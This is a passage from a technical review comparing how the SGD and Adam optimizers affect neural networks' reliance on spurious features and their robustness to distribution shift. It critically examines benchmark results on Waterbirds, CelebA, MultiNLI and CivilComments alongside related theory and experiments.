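| MNIST-CIFAR | Fixed initial rates: 0.001 for SGD, 0.0001 for Adam | After 500 epochs or at convergence |
| Boolean function | Best of several for each optimizer | At the lowest comparable training loss, and at the end |

The patch experiment rules out a difference in training loss as an explanation for its results, but not a poor choice of learning rate. The results are also single numbers without error bars, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs.

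The comparison on MNIST-CIFAR is the least controlled. Vasudeva and colleagues report neither a search over learning rates nor a common training loss. SGD's learning rate of 0.001 also looks low. Shah and colleagues started at 0.05, 50 times higher, on their version of the images, and added momentum. SGD's networks may therefore have fitted the exceptions less well than Adam's, which would lower their worst-group accuracy regardless of which features they relied on. A higher rate might not have raised that accuracy, since the networks of Shah and colleagues didn't use the photographs even at the higher rate, but their training data had no exceptions. So the size of Adam's lead on these images is uncertain, including its lead in decoded accuracy at 99%.

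The Boolean experiment is the fairest of the three because it combines tuned learning rates with a comparison at similar loss. It also tests whether SGD was just slower, since training continued past the point of comparable loss to 80,000 passes through the data. Over that period, the decoded core correlation of SGD's network stayed at 0.51 in the main run and at 0.75 with uniform starting weights, while Adam's rose from 0.87 to 0.95 and from 0.84 to 0.94, respectively. SGD's networks had stopped making progress on the core function, so within any practical training time the two optimizers differed in their final results as well as their speed.

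## Image and text benchmarks with known spurious correlations

By planting shortcuts in the data, researchers can control what a network could learn, but networks in practical use learn from photographs and sentences that nobody designed that way. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore also compared SGD and Adam on four public benchmarks, two with images and two with text, in which earlier work had identified a spurious feature. They took networks that had already learned general features from large data sets (pretraining) and trained them further on each benchmark (fine-tuning), whereas on MNIST-CIFAR they had started from random weights.

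### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the network predicts | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | The person's gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow but contain a negation |
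| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic group | 269,038 | Groups overlap |

Only Waterbirds uses edited images, in which Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the training birds of each kind on the matching background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair color and gender were already correlated, because few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" or "nothing" for contradictions, so a network can detect many contradictions without comparing the two sentences.

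*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a version of CivilComments that labels comments by which of eight identities they mention, such as female, Muslim and Black. For each identity, toxic comments that mention it form one group and non-toxic comments that mention it form another. The 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A network that associates an identity with toxicity will flag harmless comments that mention it.

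For the images, Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. For the text, they used BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. On these benchmarks too, researchers usually use SGD for images and Adam for text, specifically AdamW, a version that handles weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) separately. Sagawa and colleagues did this in 2019, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still describes it as the standard protocol. Results from this literature therefore can't show what the optimizer contributes, since it changes whenever the type of data does. Vasudeva and colleagues instead ran both optimizers on all four benchmarks.

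### Two comparisons with different patterns

Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam and SGD twice. Their preprint includes only runs with small batches (128 images or 32 texts). The NeurIPS version adds runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 and a wider search over learning rates, momentum and weight decay. Both times, they reported results from the settings and the epoch (pass through the data) with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

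These are the small-batch results in percent, averaged over four runs, with the spread between runs:

| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Adam's lead | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 1.49 | 85.74 ± 0.34 | 86.33 ± 1.09 |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 0.55 | 93.73 ± 0.32 | 94.10 ± 1.11 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 12.83 | 80.17 ± 0.78 | 81.78 ± 0.16 |
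| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 25.92 | 72.99 ± 1.68 | 83.71 ± 0.98 |

The large-batch results are averages over five runs for images and four for text:

| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Adam's lead | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.35 ± 3.26 | 76.04 ± 2.04 | 1.69 | 86.90 ± 1.09 | 87.91 ± 0.52 |
| CelebA | 67.56 ± 1.81 | 77.22 ± 8.22 | 9.66 | 93.74 ± 0.27 | 90.89 ± 1.70 |
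| MultiNLI | 65.92 ± 2.26 | 71.18 ± 2.74 | 5.26 | 81.12 ± 0.22 | 81.99 ± 0.32 |
| CivilComments | 62.89 ± 1.24 | 66.25 ± 3.05 | 3.36 | 86.68 ± 0.18 | 85.73 ± 0.58 |

Adam has the higher worst-group accuracy in all eight comparisons, but not all of these leads are clear. If the spreads are standard deviations, we can divide each lead by its standard error. With so few runs, this ratio must exceed roughly 2.4 to 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With small batches, the ratio is above 10 for both text benchmarks, but only 1.1 for Waterbirds and 0.3 for CelebA. With large batches, it is 3.0 for MultiNLI, 2.6 for CelebA, 2.0 for CivilComments and 1.0 for Waterbirds, so only the MultiNLI lead is significant. CelebA has the largest lead but falls just short of significance because Adam's runs varied so much.

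In the small-batch table, Adam does better than SGD on text and about the same on images. This pattern doesn't hold in the large-batch table, where Adam's largest lead is on CelebA, an image dataset. Its lead on CivilComments shrinks from 26 points to 3, mostly because SGD improves by 19 points. On MultiNLI both optimizers improve, SGD by almost 12 points and Adam by 4.

Vasudeva and colleagues write that Adam also has slightly better average accuracy. With small batches this is true on every benchmark, but with large batches Adam's average is 2.9 points lower than SGD's on CelebA and 1 point lower on CivilComments. They describe these averages as group-balanced, which can't be right for CelebA. SGD's worst group there scores 67.56%, so an average that counted the four groups equally could not exceed 91.9%, yet SGD's is 93.74%. The CelebA average probably weights each group by its share of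 the test set, where blond men are rare. Adam's gain on the worst group in CelebA came with a loss on much larger groups.

### How much tuning could explain

The small-batch comparison put SGD at a disadvantage on text. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam but only one, 0.001, for SGD. They ran SGD with and without momentum of 0.9, which makes steps about ten times as long when the gradient is steady, so in effect they tested two step sizes. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was still only 73%, against 92.2% for the standard AdamW model in *WILDS*. This suggests that SGD had not learned the task well, in which case the 26-point lead is weak evidence about which features SGD tends to learn.

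The image comparison was also uneven. Vasudeva and colleagues took one combination of settings per benchmark from earlier work for SGD but tried four for Adam, which makes Adam's tiny leads with small batches even less convincing.

The wider search may explain why SGD caught up on text, but the batch size changed at the same time, so we can't separate their effects. Under the cluster theory, Adam's lead should grow with the batch size, because noise in small batches makes its boundary bend less. The lead grew on CelebA but shrank on both text benchmarks.

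The choice of learning rate can distort a comparison between Adam and SGD. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. With the same learning rate for both optimizers, SGD did far better than Adam. But the same learning rate can produce steps of very different lengths, because Adam's first step ignores the size of the gradient. On three data sets with one image per class, Adam's first step was between 82 and 213 times as long as SGD's. When they rescaled Adam's learning rate to make the first steps equally long, Adam's average accuracy over six data sets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. These are ordinary accuracies, not worst-group accuracies.

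Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to settings other than the optimizer, such as weight decay and training time. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with SGD throughout. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% after 300 epochs with normal weight decay, but fell to 21.3% with very strong weight decay and to 6.7% after a single epoch. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. These averages are higher than those in the tables above, probably because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training data. On MultiNLI, stopping after 3 epochs instead of 20 changed worst-group accuracy by only 0.3 points. A difference of one or two points on Waterbirds is therefore small compared with the effect that changing the stopping time can have.

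### Why low betas worked best

In the large-batch search, Vasudeva and colleagues also varied Adam's betas. On all four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was highest with each beta at either 10⁻⁸ or 0.5, far below the defaults. With both betas at 10⁻⁸, Adam is practically signGD, and at 0.5 its moving averages mainly reflect the last two steps.

This partly fits the signGD theory, because the Adam settings that did best on real data were close to the rule that Theorem 2 analyses. The theorem also assumes an exact gradient, which large batches approximate better than small ones. SignGD is therefore a better model of these runs than of Adam at its default settings.

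The theory does not explain why low betas should beat high ones, though. In the simulated cluster task, Adam learned a bent boundary even with both betas at 0.9999. Nor do low betas protect a weak feature better against batch noise. Suppose the batch gradient for some weight is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The average step, as a fraction of the learning rate, is then

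- without memory: 2Φ(m/s) − 1
- with long averages: m / √(m² + s²)

Removing the memory shortens the average step slightly, from 0.100 to 0.080 for a weak signal with m/s = 0.1 and from 0.71 to 0.68 for m/s = 1.

The length of the runs is a more plausible explanation. With these batch sizes, fine-tuning took about 1,000 steps on Waterbirds and 800 on CelebA. At the default β₂, Adam's average of squared gradients reflects about a thousand steps, which is roughly the whole run. As with the planted bit, Adam's steps towards the core feature stay at full size only if its denominator shrinks along with the gradient, and the large early gradients still in the average slow that shrinking. A low β₂ removes this delay. The text runs were longer, roughly 1,800 and 2,800 steps, so the effect should be weaker there. Vasudeva and colleagues did not test this.

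Cattaneo and Shigida offer a different explanation, based on sharpness. Their theory favours betas that are close together when batches are large, as the best betas in the large-batch search were. But values of 0.99 and 0.99 are just as close, so closeness alone does not explain the preference for low values. The link between sharpness and worst-group accuracy is also uncertain, since Vasudeva and colleagues cite work in which flatter solutions were not reliably better under distribution shift.

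The small-batch runs used the default betas, so we don't know whether lower ones would have helped there too. Tuning the betas also meant searching over one more setting for Adam than for SGD, which has a single momentum parameter. If the search tried more combinations for Adam, it had more chances of finding one that did well on the validation data by luck.

### What worst-group accuracy measures here

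Choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy requires group labels, which someone unaware of the spurious feature would not have. It also adds noise. The Waterbirds validation set contains fewer than 150 waterbirds on land, so if a network classifies three quarters of them correctly, sampling error alone is nearly 4 points, more than twice Adam's lead on this benchmark.

The selection rule picks the epoch at which worst-group performance was highest, and this epoch may come at a different training loss for each optimizer. The comparison therefore measures how good a network each optimizer can produce when we know which group to watch, not which features the two would use after fitting the training data equally well.

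On CivilComments, the balance between the two labels also affects worst-group accuracy. Toxic comments are a minority, and the standard model in *WILDS* missed many of them. Its accuracy was only 57.4% on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. When *WILDS* sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2% and average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. This change used no information about identities, but it made the model more likely to call a comment toxic, which is enough to raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments.

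Adam's large-batch result on CivilComments and its result on CelebA show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with higher worst-group accuracy and lower average accuracy. Some of Adam's lead could therefore come from predicting the rarer label more often rather than from relying less on the spurious feature. Decoded accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, because its balanced retraining gives both networks the same balance between the labels. Vasudeva and colleagues report decoded accuracy for MNIST-CIFAR but not for these four benchmarks, so the evidence here that Adam's networks contain richer features is indirect.

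### Separating data, architecture and tuning

Even with perfect tuning, the four benchmarks could not show whether Adam's advantage depends on the type of data, because the architecture and pretraining differ along with the data. Both image benchmarks use ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained to classify photographs, and both text benchmarks use BERT, a transformer pretrained to predict words. The pretrained networks already have many useful features, so fine-tuning may mostly change how much weight these features get. If BERT's features suit Adam better than ResNet-50's do, the results would look like a difference between text and images.

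Some evidence suggests that architecture matters. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers fine-tuned on images were generally more accurate with AdamW than with SGD, and that SGD came close only at the higher learning rates. One would expect this pattern with text, but here it appears with images. The figures are again ordinary accuracies, and because the gap depended on the learning rate, tuning could explain it.

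A better experiment would train a convolutional network and a transformer on both images and text, giving both networks the same pretraining for each type of data. The likely cause of Adam's lead would be architecture if the lead appeared with transformers on both types of data, and the data if it appeared on text with both networks. To rule out tuning as the explanation, each optimizer should get the same number of trials at each batch size, over a range of learning rates wide enough that the best one is not at the edge. The researchers should compare networks at equal training loss, with balanced labels, and also report decoded accuracy.

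They would also need many more runs. With spreads like those in the tables, they would need about 35 runs per optimizer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point lead on Waterbirds. Four or five runs are enough only for differences as large as those on text with small batches.

No one seems to have independently repeated the four-benchmark comparison yet. The closest test so far is the planted-pixel experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, which also varied the pixel's brightness. SGD did better than Adam when the pixel was faint, but a brighter pixel hurt SGD more. Which optimizer does better may therefore depend on the strength of the spurious feature, and each of the four benchmarks provides only one strength. Researchers could vary this strength on Waterbirds by changing the share of birds on the matching background.

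## Other evidence on optimizers and distribution shift

The idea that Adam learns more robust features is recent. In older work on images, networks trained with Adam usually fitted the training data about as well as those trained with SGD but did worse on new images. The theory behind this result is that Adam takes full-sized steps on weak signals, the same property that bends its boundary in the cluster task. Results on text are mixed, and one explanation for Adam's success there does not involve complex features.

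### Full-sized steps on useless inputs

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a linear task that SGD solves perfectly and adaptive methods do not. Adaptive methods are those that, like Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad, rescale each gradient entry by its past size. Each example has three kinds of input:

- one input that equals the label, +1 or −1
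- two inputs that always equal 1
- inputs that equal 1 for this example and 0 for all others (one such input if the label is positive, five if it is negative)

Only the input that equals the label helps with new examples. Starting from zero weights and using squared error, GD finds the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ₂ norm. The adaptive methods find one in which every weight they use has the same size. With six positive and four negative training examples, the weights work out as follows:

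| | GD | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the label input | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant input | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weight on an input unique to a positive example | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight on an input unique to a negative example | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Output for a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Output for a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |

Both solutions fit all ten training examples exactly, but the adaptive one labels every new example positive. It classifies the negative training examples correctly only because of their unique inputs, which never occur again. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that SGD's solution to this task is also more robust to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to mislead the model.

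However, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* that any amount of weight decay gives a linear task like this a single best solution. Both kinds of optimizer reach it if training runs long enough, so the difference between them disappears. They therefore looked for a difference that persists with weight decay, and found one in a small convolutional network.

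Their artificial images consist of two patches. The feature patch has one nonzero input, whose sign gives the label. The noise patch has many small random values, plus a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign. For illustration, take 100 training images per class and 100 noise inputs per image with a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose that no two images share a noise input. Early in training, a neuron responds about equally to the feature and to the noise in any one image. The two optimizers then change these responses at different rates:

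- GD strengthens the response to the feature about 100 times as fast as the response to one image's noise, because all 100 images of the class push on the same weight.
- SignGD moves every weight by η, which adds η to the response to the feature but about 8η to the response to the noise, because the 100 small noise inputs add up.

SignGD and Adam therefore fit each image using its noise. Once the network relies on the noise patch, the reversed copy of the feature dominates the gradient for the feature's weight, and that weight changes sign. Weight decay cannot undo this, because the loss has many minima and training has already settled near a bad one. In a simulation, both optimizers reached zero training error, but test error was 0% for GD and 88.4% for Adam. An error rate that far above 50% is consistent with the network having learned the feature backwards.

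Adam's full-sized steps favour whatever covers more inputs, whether or not it is useful. This may have helped Adam in the experiment with the coloured patch, where the digit covered many inputs and the shortcut only a few. In Zou and colleagues' setup, the feature is in one input and the noise is in many, so the steps favour the noise.

### Noise at different frequencies

Real images also contain directions that a network could ignore with little loss of accuracy. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) split images into spatial frequencies, from broad gradations of brightness to fine checkerboard patterns. They removed more than half of these components from the training images, starting with either the highest frequencies or the weakest components, and accuracy on the original test images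 barely changed. Training therefore does little to constrain how a network responds to the removed components.

Ma and colleagues trained networks on seven image data sets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. Accuracy on clean test images was similar. They then measured accuracy on images with random noise or adversarial perturbations and averaged the results. On this average, SGD beat both adaptive methods on all seven data sets. Its lead over Adam averaged 9.6 percentage points and ranged from 3.5 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 16.4 on Caltech101 (photographs of objects).

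To locate the weakness, they confined the noise to one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. As the band's frequency increased, the noise soon stopped affecting the networks trained with SGD but could still seriously harm the others. On CIFAR-100, noise in the middle to upper bands was especially harmful.

SignGD can put weight on a frequency that the data do not contain. Suppose the training images have three pixels and never contain the fastest pattern, (1, −2, 1). The gradient then never contains it either, so GD leaves the weight on that frequency at its starting value. SignGD changes the weight because taking the sign of the gradient can introduce the pattern. For example, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has no component along the pattern, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, but its sign, (1, 1, −1), does, since 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. This is the rotation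 problem again, because frequencies are not aligned with the pixel axes on which signGD acts.

In the three-input simulation, the worst-case error under perturbation was only about 15% higher with signGD than with GD. The effect could be larger for real images, which have far more unused frequencies, but the theory does not predict its size. Ma and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much a change in the input can change each network's output. SGD had the lowest bound on every data set, but differences in the bound did not closely match differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% higher than SGD's, but Adam's accuracy under perturbation was more than 10 percentage points lower.

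These results concern corrupted inputs rather than changes in how a feature relates to the label. Responding to more directions gives a network more ways to recognise a bird when the background is misleading, but it also makes the network easier to disturb with noise.

### Large comparisons on shifted images

The early experiments on real data measured ordinary test accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 7.65% with SGD and 9.60% with RMSProp, the best adaptive method. They tuned the initial learning rate and its decay but left ε and the betas at their defaults. Others later found that Adam never does worse than SGD with momentum if ε is also tuned. This is not very surprising, since a very large ε turns Adam into SGD with momentum.

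In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) took this objection into account by tuning ε over a wider range than practitioners use, but not so wide that Adam stopped being adaptive. They trained more than 20,000 models with five optimizers on ten data sets, two of them text, and tested each model on data that differed from its training data. The shifts included new camera locations, sketches in place of photographs, and swapped backgrounds.

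The best non-adaptive optimizer beat the best adaptive one on 10 of 12 tasks, though on four of them it led by less than one point. SGD with momentum alone also beat Adam on the same 10 tasks, so the result is not explained by the comparison including three non-adaptive optimizers and only two adaptive ones. The researchers selected these models using data from the test domain, which nobody has before deployment. When they compared the most accurate SGD with momentum and Adam models at equal accuracy on ordinary data, SGD won 11 of 12 tasks.

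Naganuma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, then replaced the background of each test image with that of another image. The best accuracy on these altered images was 80.1% with SGD and 77.9% with Adam, although the two did equally well on the original images. This is evidence against a general rule that Adam makes networks rely less on backgrounds. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did slightly better than SGD on Waterbirds, but they used a pretrained network and a dataset in which background and label were much more strongly correlated.

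The largest exception was Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but the correlation reverses in the test. With a small convolutional network, RMSProp reached 89.3% accuracy and Adam 73.9%, while the best non-adaptive optimizer reached 40.6%. Naganuma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying that the adaptive methods memorised the training images and so did not learn the colour rule. But they also say that a network that has learned the correct rule can reach only 85% because of random label noise, so the digit's shape cannot account for all of RMSProp's 89.3%. Because models were selected on the test domain, the chosen one may have happened to use colour in reverse. With a larger network, ResNet-20, the advantage disappeared, and SGD with momentum and Adam both classified about a third of the test images correctly.

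### Fine-tuning and the first layer

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, report the opposite result for newer networks. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five data sets with distribution shifts, including Waterbirds. The models were four vision transformers, two ResNets, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. For each optimizer, they tried six learning rates and chose the one with the best accuracy on ordinary validation data. AdamW's average accuracy was 4 points higher than SGD's under shift, but only 1.2 points higher on ordinary test data.

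Almost all of this lead came from the transformers and ConvNeXt. In these models, the first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the other layers. SGD uses the same learning rate for every layer, so it either changes the first layer too much or the others too little. AdamW avoids this problem by rescaling the steps.

Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the first layer, which contains less than 1% of a transformer's weights, and fine-tuning the rest with SGD. The table gives percent accuracy under distribution shift. The Waterbirds rows are averages over the models named.

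| | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and data sets | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Waterbirds, transformers and ConvNeXt | 68.2 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNets | 76.7 | 77.1 | 76.4 |

Freezing the layer removed AdamW's lead, even on a benchmark with a well-known spurious feature. It raised AdamW's average by only 0.5 points, which fits with AdamW having already avoided the damage. If AdamW had won because it learns richer features, freezing one small layer should not have been enough for SGD to catch up.

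The large gradients seem to come from pretraining. The transformers and ConvNeXt had been pretrained with AdamW, and the ResNets with SGD. When Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture with each optimizer, only the AdamW version had unusually large gradients in its first layer, and it did worse under distribution shift when they fine-tuned it with SGD. Changes to the architecture mattered less.

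This suggests another explanation for the small-batch results on the four subgroup benchmarks, where Adam clearly beat SGD with BERT but barely did with ResNet-50. BERT's developers pretrained it with Adam, whereas SGD is the usual choice for pretraining ResNets. SGD may have done badly on text partly because it did not match the optimizer used in pretraining. Fine-tuning BERT with SGD while keeping its embedding layer frozen would test this with little compute.

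In the CLIP experiments of Mrabah and colleagues, the gap between the optimizers also came from step size. The choice of optimizer does not always affect feature quality. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained a single-layer network to find features in images of digits without labels, and adaptive optimizers offered no advantage. That network is far simpler than a vision transformer, and the experiment did not test distribution shift.

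### Rare words as a rival explanation

Adam does not always outperform SGD on text. Wilson and colleagues also trained three models for language modeling and parsing, all built on LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. SGD did slightly better on all three. One parser, for example, scored 91.24 on development data with SGD and 91.11 with Adam.

Naganuma and colleagues found a much larger gap on CivilComments, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. At the 10th percentile of the groups, which they measured instead of the worst group, SGD with momentum reached 57.7% accuracy and Adam 46.8%, although the two had similar accuracy on ordinary data. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better on the same benchmark. The two studies used different networks, measures and searches over settings, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. Because they disagree about which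 optimizer does better, their results on CivilComments are weak support for any general claim about features.

Adam's clearest advantage over SGD is in training transformers to predict the next word. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trace much of this advantage to rare words. Each word or word piece is a separate class. A few classes are very common and tens of thousands are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the text, so an optimizer that learns them slowly has a high average loss.

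Kunstner and colleagues explain the slowness with a simple model in which each class k has one weight and makes up a share πₖ of the data. The gradient for that weight is proportional to πₖ, so after t steps of GD the fraction of the initial error that remains is

(1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ

Suppose the most common class makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 0.01%. With a learning rate of 10, gradient descent eliminates the common class's error in one step, but each step removes only 0.1% of the rare class's remaining error, so 37% is left after 1,000 steps. A much higher learning rate would make the common class's weight unstable. SignGD's updates don't depend on the class frequency πₖ, so it learns both classes equally fast.

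Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version for a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. Under gradient flow, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), whereas under signGD it falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class. The proof assumes that each class has its own input axis, which they acknowledge favours signGD.

They found the same pattern in larger models. They trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and sorted the words by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. Most of these results are for training loss, but validation loss behaved similarly.

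To check that rarity was the cause, rather than something else about language, they created the same imbalance in images. They added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST, each with only five examples, by copying digits and marking them with a small barcode. The new classes made up half the data. GD made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. Results were similar for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. SGD and Adam performed about equally when the classes were balanced, but Adam did better when a few classes were common and most were rare. The gap also appeared with full batches, so the noise of small batches does not explain it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

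One experiment trained a linear model on random inputs that had no relation to the labels, so there were no features to learn, simple or complex, and the model could only memorise. Adam still learned the rare classes faster. Adam can therefore have a large advantage without any bias toward rich features.

This is a rival explanation for Adam's gains on the text benchmarks. MultiNLI has only three classes and CivilComments two, so the imbalance among words does not carry over directly, but their groups differ greatly in size. If Adam learns the small groups sooner, its worst-group accuracy will be higher when training stops, even if it has no general preference for complex features. Kunstner and colleagues note that a rare class hardly affects the average loss when there are only two classes. Worst-group accuracy, however, depends only on the worst-performing group, which is often a rare one.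 Kunstner and colleagues also suggest that rare input words, or rare visual features inside a network, could slow SGD in the same way.

### Telling the two accounts apart

In both accounts, Adam enlarges a small gradient entry. In the cluster task, the entry is small because the contributions from two common clusters have opposite signs. For a rare word, it is small because few examples contribute to it. The two accounts' predictions differ only when rarity and complexity vary separately.

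A test that gives the smallest groups more weight in SGD's loss would not distinguish between the two accounts on these benchmarks, because SGD could improve under either one. Balancing the groups also removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, which would make the shortcut less useful for reducing the loss, whichever optimizer is used.

The stacked images of digits and vehicles would allow a cleaner test with two changes:

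- Keep the rare exceptions but replace the photograph with a second digit, so that the core feature is as simple as the shortcut. If rarity explains Adam's lead, the lead should remain. If complexity explains it, the lead should mostly disappear.
- Keep the photograph but remove the exceptions, so that both features predict every training label. If rarity explains the lead, it should disappear. If Adam prefers richer features, its networks should still use the photograph more.

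Researchers should run both versions until the networks have equal loss on any exceptions, and then measure decoded accuracy. A difference that remains cannot be due only to faster learning of rare cases.

Existing results give mixed support to the rare-case account. In Shah and colleagues' data, which had no exceptions, networks trained with Adam ignored the harder features. The rare-case account predicts this, but the rotation of the data could also be the cause. Rarity cannot explain signGD's bent boundary in the cluster task, because every cluster there holds at least a quarter of the data. The cause is still unknown for the text benchmarks, where the mismatch with pretraining is a third possible explanation.

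### Settings, winners and proposed reasons

The winner changes with the setting, and so does the reason that researchers propose:

| Setting | Winner | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear task with inputs unique to each example | SGD | Adaptive methods give useless inputs full weight |
| Artificial images with a feature patch and a noise patch | GD | Adam fits noise that covers many inputs |
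| Noise and adversarial perturbations, seven image data sets | SGD | Adaptive methods put weight on unused frequencies |
| Twelve tasks with shifted test data | Non-adaptive methods on 10 | Adaptive methods overfit the training distribution |
| Colored MNIST, small network | Adaptive methods | They memorise images instead of learning the colour |
| Fine-tuning vision models pretrained with AdamW | AdamW, but about level if SGD leaves the first layer frozen | SGD changes the first layer too much |
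| Fine-tuning ResNets pretrained with SGD | About level | The first layer has no unusually large gradients |
| Next-word prediction with a transformer | Adam | SGD learns rare words slowly |

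## When learning the strongest feature first helps

An optimizer that learns the strongest feature first should resist a shortcut whenever the core feature is stronger. Sara Dragutinović and Rajesh Ranganath tested this in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the planted-pixel study in which SGD beat Adam only when the pixel was faint. They also tested Muon, a newer optimizer.

### How Muon changes the gradient

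Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and several developers of large language models have adopted it because it trains faster than Adam. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The gradient G of that matrix is a sum of components:

G = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each component connects one direction r in the layer's input to one direction q in its output, and its singular value s measures its strength. Gradient descent moves along each component in proportion to s. Muon averages the recent gradients and then sets every nonzero singular value of the average to roughly one, so the step is approximately

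q₁r₁ᵀ + q₂r₂ᵀ + …

Theorists usually analyse spectral descent, a simplified version that skips the averaging and makes the singular values exactly one. It gives every component a step of the same size, as signGD does for individual weights. The components are not tied to the input axes, so rotating the data only rotates the first layer's steps, which is not true of Adam.

### A pixel that gives the digit away

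Dragutinović and Ranganath assigned each of the ten MNIST digits its own pixel and lit that pixel in every training image of the digit. A network can therefore classify all the training images by the shape of the digit or by the position of the pixel. Four tests show which it uses:

| Test | Images | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Digit with its own pixel | The digit |
| Digit only | Digit without a pixel | The digit |
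| Misaligned, scored by digit | Digit with another digit's pixel | The digit |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | Digit with another digit's pixel | The digit that the pixel stands for |

They trained a small convolutional network from small starting weights for ten epochs. They chose the best of several learning rates for each optimizer and tested the network every 100 batches.

With the pixel at its default intensity of 1, networks trained with each of the three optimizers first became more accurate on images without the pixel, then less accurate as they began to rely on it. SGD reached the highest peak accuracy on these images, and its accuracies with and without the pixel separated later than Muon's. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD's peak fell steeply, dropping below those of Adam and Muon at an intensity of about 3.5, while Muon's hardly changed. If the images had the usual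 scale, on which white is 1, SGD lost its lead only when the pixel was far brighter than any pixel in an ordinary MNIST image.

The result also held when the shortcut was imperfect. When only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel, all three optimizers were almost perfect on images without it, because several thousand training images could be classified only by shape. The researchers therefore compared the optimizers on the misaligned images, counting an answer as correct if it matched the digit. SGD again did best with a faint pixel and lost the most accuracy as the pixel became brighter.

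Peak accuracy overstates how well all three optimizers would do in practice, because knowing when to stop requires test images without the shortcut. But stopping time does not fully explain SGD's advantage over Muon. In a 100-epoch run, SGD's accuracy on the misaligned images levelled off, and the researchers doubt that longer training would have made the network rely on the pixel.

Dragutinović and Ranganath trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer to see which features the networks represented. The classifiers recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly from the networks trained with SGD and with Muon. The networks differed in how much weight the output gave to each feature, so in this case a better set of decodable features cannot explain which optimizer did better.

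### One component at a time, or all at once

The researchers explain the difference with a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear activations such as ReLUs. With two layers, the network computes VUx, where x is the input and U and V are weight matrices. The network can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

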